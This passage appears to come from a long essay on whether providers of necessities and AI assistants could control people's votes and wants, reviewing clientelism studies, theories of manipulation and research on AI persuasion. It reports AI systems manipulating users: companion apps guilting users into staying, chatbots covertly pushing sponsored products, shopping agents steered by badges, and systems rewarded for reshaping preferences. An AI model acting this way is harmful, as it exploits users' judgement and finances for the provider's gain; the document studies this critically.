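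If the theory is right, people who become less vulnerable should ask politicians for less. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with water cisterns built for randomly chosen households in the dry northeast of Brazil. Figueiredo's summary, *Is vulnerability a determining factor in clientelism?*, puts the sample at 1,308 families, with 615 in the treatment group. The sample covered 425 neighbourhood clusters across 40 municipalities.

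Families in the treatment group asked politicians for fewer private favours, and the cisterns reduced votes for incumbent mayors, who usually have the most favours to give. The researchers used differences in rainfall as a second test of the effects of vulnerability. *Response to “A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism”*, by Bobonis and colleagues, reports that other researchers reproduced the study's results in 2023.

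Of all these studies, the cistern trial most directly tests whether a better exit option weakens a provider's power. The cisterns stored rainwater, or water delivered by lorry. Making this one necessity more secure was enough to weaken politicians' power, without making families rich or replacing everything they got from politicians. The cisterns were assigned at random, so other differences between the families are unlikely to explain the result. For the household in the example, the equivalent might be a battery and solar panels that it owned outright.

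Brazil already had a secret ballot, but it had not ended clientelism there as completely as the Chilean results might suggest. People can still show loyalty publicly, such as by going to rallies or putting up posters. They may also vote for whoever helped them out of gratitude, or because they expect that politician to help again.

Gratitude could give a provider influence without any threat. Uruguay's PANES programme paid cash to poor households whose scores on a poverty index fell on one side of a cut-off. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government transfers and political support*, compared households close to the cut-off, which were alike except in whether they had qualified. Those that had qualified were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The study covered 2,232 families, according to Ribeiro's *How do transfer policies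 affect support for the Government?*.

This support continued after the programme ended, which makes it unlikely that recipients were merely afraid of losing the money. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters know little about politicians and use policies like this one to work out what kind of government they have. If so, the recipients' support came from what they had learned about the government, and nobody was controlling them. But some may have overstated their support to the interviewer out of politeness, since the government had recently paid them.

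In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, by contrast, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) found that neither a public health insurance programme nor a cash-transfer programme in Mexico changed support for the party in power. They ran a very large randomised experiment on the insurance programme and reanalysed earlier studies of the cash-transfer programme with corrected data.

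The two results may both be right. Imai and colleagues studied programmes that politicians had no discretion over and that all the major parties supported, so voters had no obvious party to thank. Uruguay's programme also followed a fixed rule, but a new government had introduced it and could claim the credit. If this explains the difference, the household's monthly payment would give the ruling party less influence if every party had voted for it. If a firm delivered free food in its own vans, everyone would know whom to thank, as in the Uruguayan case.

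### When dependence became control

Providers in these cases got the most control when several of the following were true:

- They could find out who had disobeyed. Ford had to send people into workers' homes, which was expensive. A company that runs a family's kitchen camera and AI assistant would already have most of the information it needed. Voting would still be secret, but little else in the family's life would be.
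- People stood to lose much more than the thing in dispute. Pullman's tenants risked their jobs by moving house, and Chilean farm workers risked their homes by voting the wrong way. A company that sold food, housing and medicine as a single subscription would put its customers in the same position.
- Rivals were absent or wanted the same thing. Mines competed for miners, but a firm that needs no workers competes only for customers, and this does not protect people who have nothing to spend.
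- The provider had something to gain. Landlords wanted friendly governments, and Ford wanted reliable workers.
- The law permitted the threat, or the state helped to carry it out. Federal troops helped to defeat the Pullman boycott, while an Illinois court and a Chilean electoral reform took power away from owners. The legal remedies worked because the owners did not control the institutions that imposed them.

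We can't tell from these cases how often dependence turns into control. Historians know a lot about Pullman because his workers went on strike, and a company town where the owner asked for nothing would have left fewer records. The Russian survey comes closest to measuring this rate, but it covers a single election under a government that wanted employers' help.

An automated firm would often lack these providers' motives. Ford cared about thrift and marriage largely because it thought settled men made better workers. A food company run by machines would gain nothing from a customer's thrift, and might profit more if he spent more. It would need some other reason to supervise his private life, such as its owners' desire for status or their belief that they know how people should live. Pullman seems to have held such a belief, since he told the commission that his town would improve his workers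 and their children.

The same firm would also be free of some restraints that earlier companies faced. Coal companies kept their prices down because they needed miners, and railway workers could help Pullman's strikers because their own labor kept the trains running. In a fully automated economy, a household would have no workers elsewhere to strike on its behalf.

The evidence about votes probably applies best to a post-scarcity economy. A firm whose machines produce everything still wants low taxes and lenient regulators. As long as elections decide taxes and regulation, the firm has much the same reason to influence its customers' votes as a Chilean landowner had to influence his workers' votes.

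## When influence on what people want becomes control

A Chilean landowner could make his workers vote for a party they disliked, but making them like it would have been much harder. Premise 5 is that AI lets a provider shape what people want. However, other people already partly shape almost everything we want, and an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be of little use. To assess the premise, we need to distinguish control from the influence that parents, teachers and shopkeepers have always had.

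### What an assistant can do to a shopping list

Suppose the household's assistant orders the soup.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells the father that the usual soup now contains nuts | What he knows |
| Persuading | Recommends a low-salt soup because of the grandmother's heart, and shows him her doctor's advice | Which reasons he has considered |
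| Arranging choices | Puts its owner's soup at the top of the list, already ticked | Which choice takes least effort |
| Forming habits | Reorders the same soup every Thursday until nobody thinks about soup | What he does without deciding |
| Narrowing options | Leaves a rival's soup off the list | What he thinks he can choose |
| Manipulating | Learns that he accepts dearer plans when he is worried about the grandmother, and makes its offers on those evenings | How he decides |

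Informing is usually harmless and manipulating is usually harmful, but the others are harder to judge. Persuasion can mislead even if every argument is true, because the assistant chooses which arguments to make. If it mentions salt only when a rival's soup is salty, the father will get a distorted view of the soups. Putting one soup at the top of the list may not affect his taste at first, but after eating it for two years he may well prefer it.

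*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a popular definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily discover by examining what affected their decision. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, so someone who gives in to a threat at least knows why. The father doesn't know why the offers come on bad evenings, so he can't allow for it. Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, not their finances, so on this view the assistant wrongs him even if the more expensive plan is good value.

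Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because manipulation can be open. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is, since a salesman hasn't manipulated a car buyer who sees through his trick. Governments might then conclude that they only need to educate the public and can leave salesmen alone.

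Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants somebody to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing it. This fits AI assistants well, because an assistant that a company trains to maximise sales may learn to exploit worried people without anyone at the company having decided that it should. But the definition also covers many parents of small children, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A definition between the two, which covers both the father and Zaire, is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, often without their knowledge.

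### Galbraith, Hayek and wants that producers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), that production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, passively when people want what their neighbours have and actively through advertising. He was attacking the idea that rich societies urgently need to produce more. If people want more goods only because companies produce and advertise them, satisfying those wants is a poor reason to make the extra goods. He compared economists who ignore this to a humanitarian who raises money for more hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor keeps them full by knocking down pedestrians with his car.

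Galbraith also thought that people become easier to persuade as they get richer. He argued that a hungry man doesn't need an advertiser to tell him about food, but that people whose physical needs are easily met may not know what they want. If so, people in a post-scarcity economy would be unusually open to persuasion. This seems only partly true of necessities, since few advertisers could talk the grandmother out of wanting her heart medication, but an assistant might well influence which clinic she trusts to supply it.

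Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that society forms most wants, and thought the innate ones were probably confined to food, shelter and sex, but he argued that this doesn't make the others unimportant. Nobody wanted to read novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. By Galbraith's reasoning, all literature would be of little value.

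Hayek's second point, which bears more directly on premise 5, is that no single producer can "determine" what consumers want. Producers together help to form people's tastes, but they don't coordinate their efforts, and each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences. Hayek conceded that if one producer could determine consumers' wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He also considered a consumer under pressure from only one producer, and thought that the much more powerful example of other people would soon offset any harm.

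Hayek's first point holds whatever the technology. If the assistant has given the father a taste for Portuguese soup, that alone is no more reason to complain than if a neighbour had done so. Hayek's second point depends on how many producers there are and what they can do.

Suppose a person's taste for something is the average of the pushes it gets from everyone trying to influence it. If one of twenty sellers pushes 10 units harder, the taste moves by half a unit. If one of only two sellers does, it moves by 5. But if all the sellers push 10 units harder in the same direction, it moves by 10, however many there are. Rival sellers may therefore cancel out each other's efforts to promote a particular brand, but not their efforts to promote something they all want, such as cameras in kitchens or opposition to a tax on AI companies.

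Real people don't average influences so neatly, and Hayek's other safeguard, the example of other people, could still protect the father. But the neighbours may use the same assistant. Hayek noted that consumers whom a producer has persuaded go on to influence others by example, so if one company has influenced most of the street, the neighbours' example will reinforce its efforts. This is harder to notice than the influence of a billboard, which everyone sees and can laugh at together, because an assistant can give each neighbour a different reason for wanting the same thing.

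Hayek might answer that two competitors are still far better than one. In *The Meaning of Competition*, a 1946 lecture, he argued that the difference between competition and no competition is much greater than that between perfect and imperfect competition. He also described competition as a process that forms people's opinions about what is best and cheapest. This second point counts against him if one company's assistant makes all of a family's comparisons, because the family then sees the results of competition only as that company presents them.

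Hayek's reply is therefore weaker when there are few providers, but it still has some force. The father still talks to the grandmother at dinner, his children still go to school, and he can taste the soup. Only evidence can settle how strong these other influences are compared with a tailored assistant.

### Whether contentment shows that nothing is wrong

The household might be happy with what its provider has taught it to want. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that such contentment could be the result of power. In the first dimension of power, one side wins an open conflict, and in the second, it keeps an issue from being discussed. In Lukes's third dimension, the powerful prevent conflict by getting others to want what suits them. Lukes adds in a 2012 encyclopedia entry on power that they may do this unintentionally and that the people they influence usually take an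 active part.

Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, distinguishes people who dominate others knowingly from those who do so unknowingly, and thinks the two cases differ morally. A company whose assistant has learned by trial and error to make customers loyal might belong in the second group until somebody studies its records, but its customers are in much the same position either way.

Lukes defines exercising power over people as affecting them in a way contrary to their interests, according to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013). To apply this definition to contented people, we have to know their interests independently of what they say they want. One of the main criticisms of Lukes, according to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013), is that he defines these interests by hypothetical desires. If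 people's real interests are whatever they would want if the powerful didn't influence them, somebody else has to work out what that is.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster looked instead at how a preference had formed. The title comes from the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, which Elster thought forms without the person intending it. He distinguished it from deliberate changes of character, as when someone who can no longer run decides to take up chess, and from learning. If the fox had tasted the grapes and disliked them, he would still dislike them when they were within reach, but a merely adaptive preference may reverse once the option comes back. The father's loyalty to his provider could be adaptive or learned, and his response to a good offer from a rival would help show which.

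Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in a dry region of India who lacked reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them it could be different. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live, and proposed that governments guarantee a list of central capabilities, such as being able to have good health and adequate food.

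Critics replied that this invites paternalism. If poor people's contentment may only show that they have adapted, officials can dismiss anything they say in favour of their own lives. In a 2002 essay, the philosopher Uma Narayan discussed veiled women in Old Delhi who disliked some aspects of veiling but valued the standing it gave them. They had made a reasonable bargain with limited options, and it would be insulting to treat them as dupes. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational, and that the test is whether people endorse them on reflection. For example, nearly everyone gives up some childhood ambition and is better off for it.

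Nussbaum answered that governments should give people capabilities and let them choose whether to use them. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. This answers part of the charge well, although somebody still has to decide which capabilities go on the list.

The charge also has less force against restrictions on a company than on a family. A regulator can make the assistant show rival soups, or forbid it to time its offers to the father's moods, without knowing what he should want, but would need to know that to order him to change providers. The provider could also misuse the idea of real interests by claiming that its assistant understood the family's better than the family did.

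### Which preferences should judge the result

Engineers who build assistants can't avoid this problem, because training requires a measure of success. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when the measure is people's preferences and the AI system can change those preferences. They describe preferences with a reward function, which gives a score to each thing the system does. The total score is

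*U* = Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*),

where *a*ₜ is what the system does at step *t* and *θ* is the state of mind from which somebody judges it. If people never changed, there would be only one *θ*. Once the system can change them, its designers have to decide which *θ* to use.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates each showing at −100 before he changes and +100 afterwards. Showing him conspiracy theories three times therefore scores −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. Scoring each showing by his preferences at the time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. This third method resembles the way many recommender systems learn from clicks.

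Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the preferences and found a problem with each.

| What the system maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by their final preferences | Any influence is fine if people approve of it afterwards |
| Satisfaction by their initial preferences | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
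| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on these, and can still influence them badly |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how preferences would have developed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of "correct" preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
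| Improvement by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The first row matters most for a company that trains its assistant on customer satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. They proved that if the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person could ever be, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change. The person may hate the change while it is happening, but that dissatisfaction ends and the extra satisfaction continues, as with a family that has stopped caring about fresh vegetables and is easier to please for the rest of its life.

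Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to spend a month changing somebody's politics, but it will tend to serve clickbait because the later loss of trust doesn't count against it.

The influence in Bob's case seems plainly bad, but Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make it seem desirable. For example, the system might be coaxing somebody through the first miserable weeks of exercise. Because the scores are the same in both stories, no formula that uses only the scores could rate the exercise as good and the conspiracy theories as bad. The scores leave out how the change happened and what people think of being changed in that way. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's preferences cover changes in their own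 preferences, which their model doesn't allow directly.

The examples are deliberately simple and the paper contains no experiments on real users, so it shows that each measure can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people regularly help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Testing possible criteria for control

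Three cases help test what should count as control. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions people from before birth to enjoy the work and pleasures of their caste, and gives them a drug for any remaining unhappiness. In the second, a music recommender leads the mother by small steps from pop songs to string quartets, which she comes to love. In the third, a year ago the father planned to move the family to another provider, but he no longer wants to.

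One possible criterion is whether people would endorse the process if they knew about it. The mother would probably be amused and grateful. The father would have nothing to object to if the food had improved, but he would probably be furious if the assistant had told him stories about botched transfers between clinics whenever he was worried about the grandmother. The criterion works well in these cases, but less well for Huxley's citizens, who know about their conditioning and approve of it. The novel opens with students touring the factory where it happens and admiringly taking notes. The conditioning was designed partly to produce this approval, and the citizens have no earlier, unconditioned selves to consult.

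We could instead ask what would change a person's want, which is more useful than asking only whether they could have wanted otherwise. Huxley's lowest caste could not have, whereas the mother could have skipped the quartets, and the recommender would have tried something else. But most parents couldn't stop loving their children either, and nobody thinks this shows that someone controls them. The mother would have lost interest if the quartets had been badly played. The father might not want to leave again even if his service became much worse or he saw a rival's offer that his assistant hadn't selected. In that case, his wish to stay no longer has much to do with how good the provider is.

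The third criterion is who gains. In Huxley's novel, the state conditions workers to hate the countryside but love country sports, so that they will pay for transport and equipment without enjoying anything that is free. The father's provider also gains when he stays. But so does the music company if the mother keeps her subscription, and that doesn't make her taste in music suspect. People who sincerely believe they know how others should live may also control them while gaining very little. Who gains is therefore a good guide to where to look for control, but not proof of it.

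None of the criteria is enough alone, but together they suggest a definition. A provider controls what somebody wants to the extent that it can decide in advance what that person will want and make them want it, regardless of how good it is or what else they could easily find out. Huxley's state has this power almost completely. The music company has very little of it, because it can offer the mother quartets but can't make her like bad ones. Like leverage, this power can exist without being used.

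The definition suggests an experiment that the father's provider could easily run. It could give randomly chosen customers different versions of the assistant while keeping the food, prices and clinics the same, and then count how many in each group wanted to leave. Suppose 20% want to leave with one version and 5% with another. Both groups got the same service, so it can't explain the difference, but one version may have told customers more of the truth about it. To find out, somebody would have to show both groups the same independent comparison with rival providers. If the difference disappeared, the two versions had mostly given customers different information. If it remained, the company could change how many people wanted to leave without improving anything they were paying for, even when those people knew the alternatives.

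## How far AI systems change beliefs, purchases and attachments

Researchers have run experiments on how AI systems affect political opinions, book orders and loneliness. The effects are often large within the hour and much smaller a few months later. Few of the experiments had people use the same assistant for even a month.

### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much conversations with AI models changed political opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average to one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The models shifted ratings by an average of 10.6 points when instructed to rely on facts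 and evidence, and by 8.3 points when simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people fear is how AI will persuade, added only about 0.4 points. But the models in these tests had little information about their listeners: the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it, and in some versions nine personal details such as age and party. The father's assistant would have years of information about what he has bought, read and worried about, and these tests don't show how much that would help it persuade him.

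Training mattered more. The researchers had a model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A rival firm or a consumer group could therefore build a persuasive assistant, which supports Hayek's view that no single producer determines what people want. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

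### AI against debaters and canvassers

A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how large a shift a person could produce in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

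| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned a bonus that grew with their effect relative to the AI's. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

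The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. The father can judge a soup for himself, but he is unlikely to check 37 claims about how rival clinics handle transfers.

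In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as how they answer surveys, although a pound that somebody has just received is easy to give away.

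In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the opinion questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 36–42% of GPT-4o's after one month in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the shift disappears within a few months and that a small part may last much longer.

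People also resist persuaders they distrust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. A rival could therefore make a provider's assistant less persuasive by convincing customers that it was biased, though the provider could do the same to the rival's.

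### Suggestions while people write

The family's assistant also helps the father write his complaints to the clinic, and it could influence him as he writes without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

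*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, using an assistant that offered slanted suggestions for completing sentences. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a Cornell doctoral student who worked on the study, told PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that such suggestions already surround people in services like Gmail and Google Docs. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a short news digest from Particle.news, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, or about 12 points out of 100. If the digest is right, autocomplete moved people about as far as 15 minutes of argument with a frontier model.

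According to the same digest, most participants did not notice the slant, and warnings about possible bias hardly reduced its effect. The warnings about ChatGPT's politics may have worked better because people learned from them which way the bias ran and that it ran against them. With only a general notice that AI can be biased, readers don't know what to correct for. Both writing studies measured attitudes soon after the task, so the shift may have faded as quickly as the effect of a conversation.

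*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased chatbots changed people's opinions and how they divided a public budget, sometimes against their own party's position. Participants who recognised the bias were swayed nearly as much as those who did not. Chatbots on both sides used much the same techniques but framed the issue differently, for example as a question of security or of fairness.

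### Sponsored books and expensive flights

A company that sells food has more reason to influence purchases than opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. Afterwards they asked people whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column below gives the share of the books people named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no favouring.

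| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

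Putting sponsored books at the top of a list had very little effect on how often people chose them, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Persuasion had a large effect, which labels did not reliably reduce. Results were similar across five AI models.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. The persuasive chatbot therefore had considerable control over which book people chose, redirecting about 39 in every 100 shoppers compared with the search engine.

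But the shoppers did not want the books very much. When the researchers offered a dollar instead, roughly two thirds of people took it, with about the same share in every group. In a pilot that offered two dollars, nearly everyone took the money. Most people who kept their books still wanted them after the researchers revealed which were sponsored. The share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can settle a choice between things people know and care little about, which include most groceries but not the grandmother's medication or the family's home.

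A sponsored book cost these shoppers nothing extra. But in an earlier experiment, most of 23 AI models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after a gentle instruction from the company operating them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of that work and found a simple defence. When the user added a request of about thirty tokens, sponsored recommendations became 47 times rarer across ten open-weight models and disappeared in two OpenAI models. Neither experiment measured what people bought. The defence also depends on users suspecting something, and a company that noticed people using it could train its assistant to get round it.

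Some evidence also comes from everyday use. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. It compared the week after an assistant recommended a brand with earlier weeks for the same people, including only those who had shown no recent interest in the brand when it was recommended. The share who searched for the brand rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share who viewed its products at an online shop rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for competing brands that the assistant had not mentioned hardly changed.

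Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement and did not disclose how many people it tracked. Some users might have looked up the brand anyway, and the data do not include purchases. Even so, about 96 of every 100 recommendations led to no additional search. That is a useful corrective to the 61% in the bookshop, where customers had to choose something before they left.

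### When the assistant does the buying

An assistant that orders the groceries itself doesn't have to persuade anyone. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had AI agents choose among eight versions of a product, such as toothpaste or washing machines. They randomly varied each item's position, price, rating and badges over thousands of trials. In their model, each product *j* has a score *U* that depends on these features, and the agent picks it with probability

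*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ).

Adding *β* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(*β*). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises those odds to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
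|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertisements but favoured products with the shop's own endorsement badge. With the badge, a product could cost 92% more and Claude would still be as likely to buy it. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. A company that owned both the shop and the assistant could therefore steer a family's purchases through badges and page layout, without paying for advertisements or telling the assistant to favour any product.

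When an AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which AI agent was shopping. An update to Gemini made it favor products in the top row of the page instead of the bottom row, which moved sales between products that had not changed.

Allouah and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers, who also favour the top of a page. The models date from 2025, and the newer ones made fewer simple mistakes, such as failing to choose the cheapest of several identical items. An agent's biases also change what the family receives before they change what the family wants.

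### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear only to adults on the free and cheapest plans, and they are labeled and kept separate from the answer. The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see the conversations. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. It does not place ads near discussions of health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

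OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced that ChatGPT Ads would be available in 89 countries, that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, and that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week. Revenue of $1 billion a year is less than a dollar per weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of room to earn more from each of them.

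If OpenAI keeps to its rules, its advertisements are more like the search results in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, which had almost no effect, than like the persuasive chatbot. But a company might be tempted to change such rules, because letting the bookshop's chatbot argue for the sponsored product more than doubled that product's sales. Customers would be unlikely to notice, and outsiders would have trouble checking because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, they would need the system's instructions and logs. In September, OpenAI began testing agents that businesses sponsor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. An agent that talks to customers on a sponsor's behalf could come closer to the persuasive chatbot, even if everyone knows who is paying for it.

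### Company and attachment

Some people talk to an AI system mainly for company, and the provider of a companion app gains when they stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps, including Character.ai and Talkie, reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, collected 200 replies from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies told the user it was too early to go, some suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Because GPT played the user, this part of the study is evidence of what the apps do but not of how people respond.

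Companion apps may also help their users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, so the chatbot caused only part of the improvement. The analysis excluded everyone who dropped out before the seventh day, and the chatbot may have helped those people least.

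A longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gave less encouraging results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. The researchers paid each participant $100 and measured loneliness, dependence and problematic use with standard questionnaires, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot.

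People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it compares kinds of use and can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day, which is probably far fewer than the household would exchange with an assistant that runs its kitchen and calendar.

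*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be taking over people's judgement. In some, Claude agreed that others were persecuting the user, gave confident moral verdicts on people the user described, or wrote intimate messages that users apparently sent word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case, though severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. At one in a thousand, somebody who has three conversations a day would have about one such conversation a year.

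The study measures the potential for harm but does not follow users to see whether their judgement got worse. It is still worrying that conversations with this potential became more common over time and that users rated them more highly than others. A company that trained its assistant on customers' ratings would therefore unintentionally encourage such conversations, much as Carroll and colleagues' simple model would predict.

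### From one conversation to a whole population

A large effect in one conversation can become a small one across a country. As an illustration, suppose an assistant shifts opinions by 8 points, 40% of the shift lasts, and it has the conversation with 30% of the population. Average opinion then moves by

8 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.96,

or about 1 point out of 100. The first two numbers are close to the results one month after a conversation with GPT-4o, and the third is invented. With the 14% that lasted five to ten months in the later study, average opinion would move by only about 0.3 points. A movement of this size might decide a close referendum, but it would not make a country fond of cameras in kitchens.

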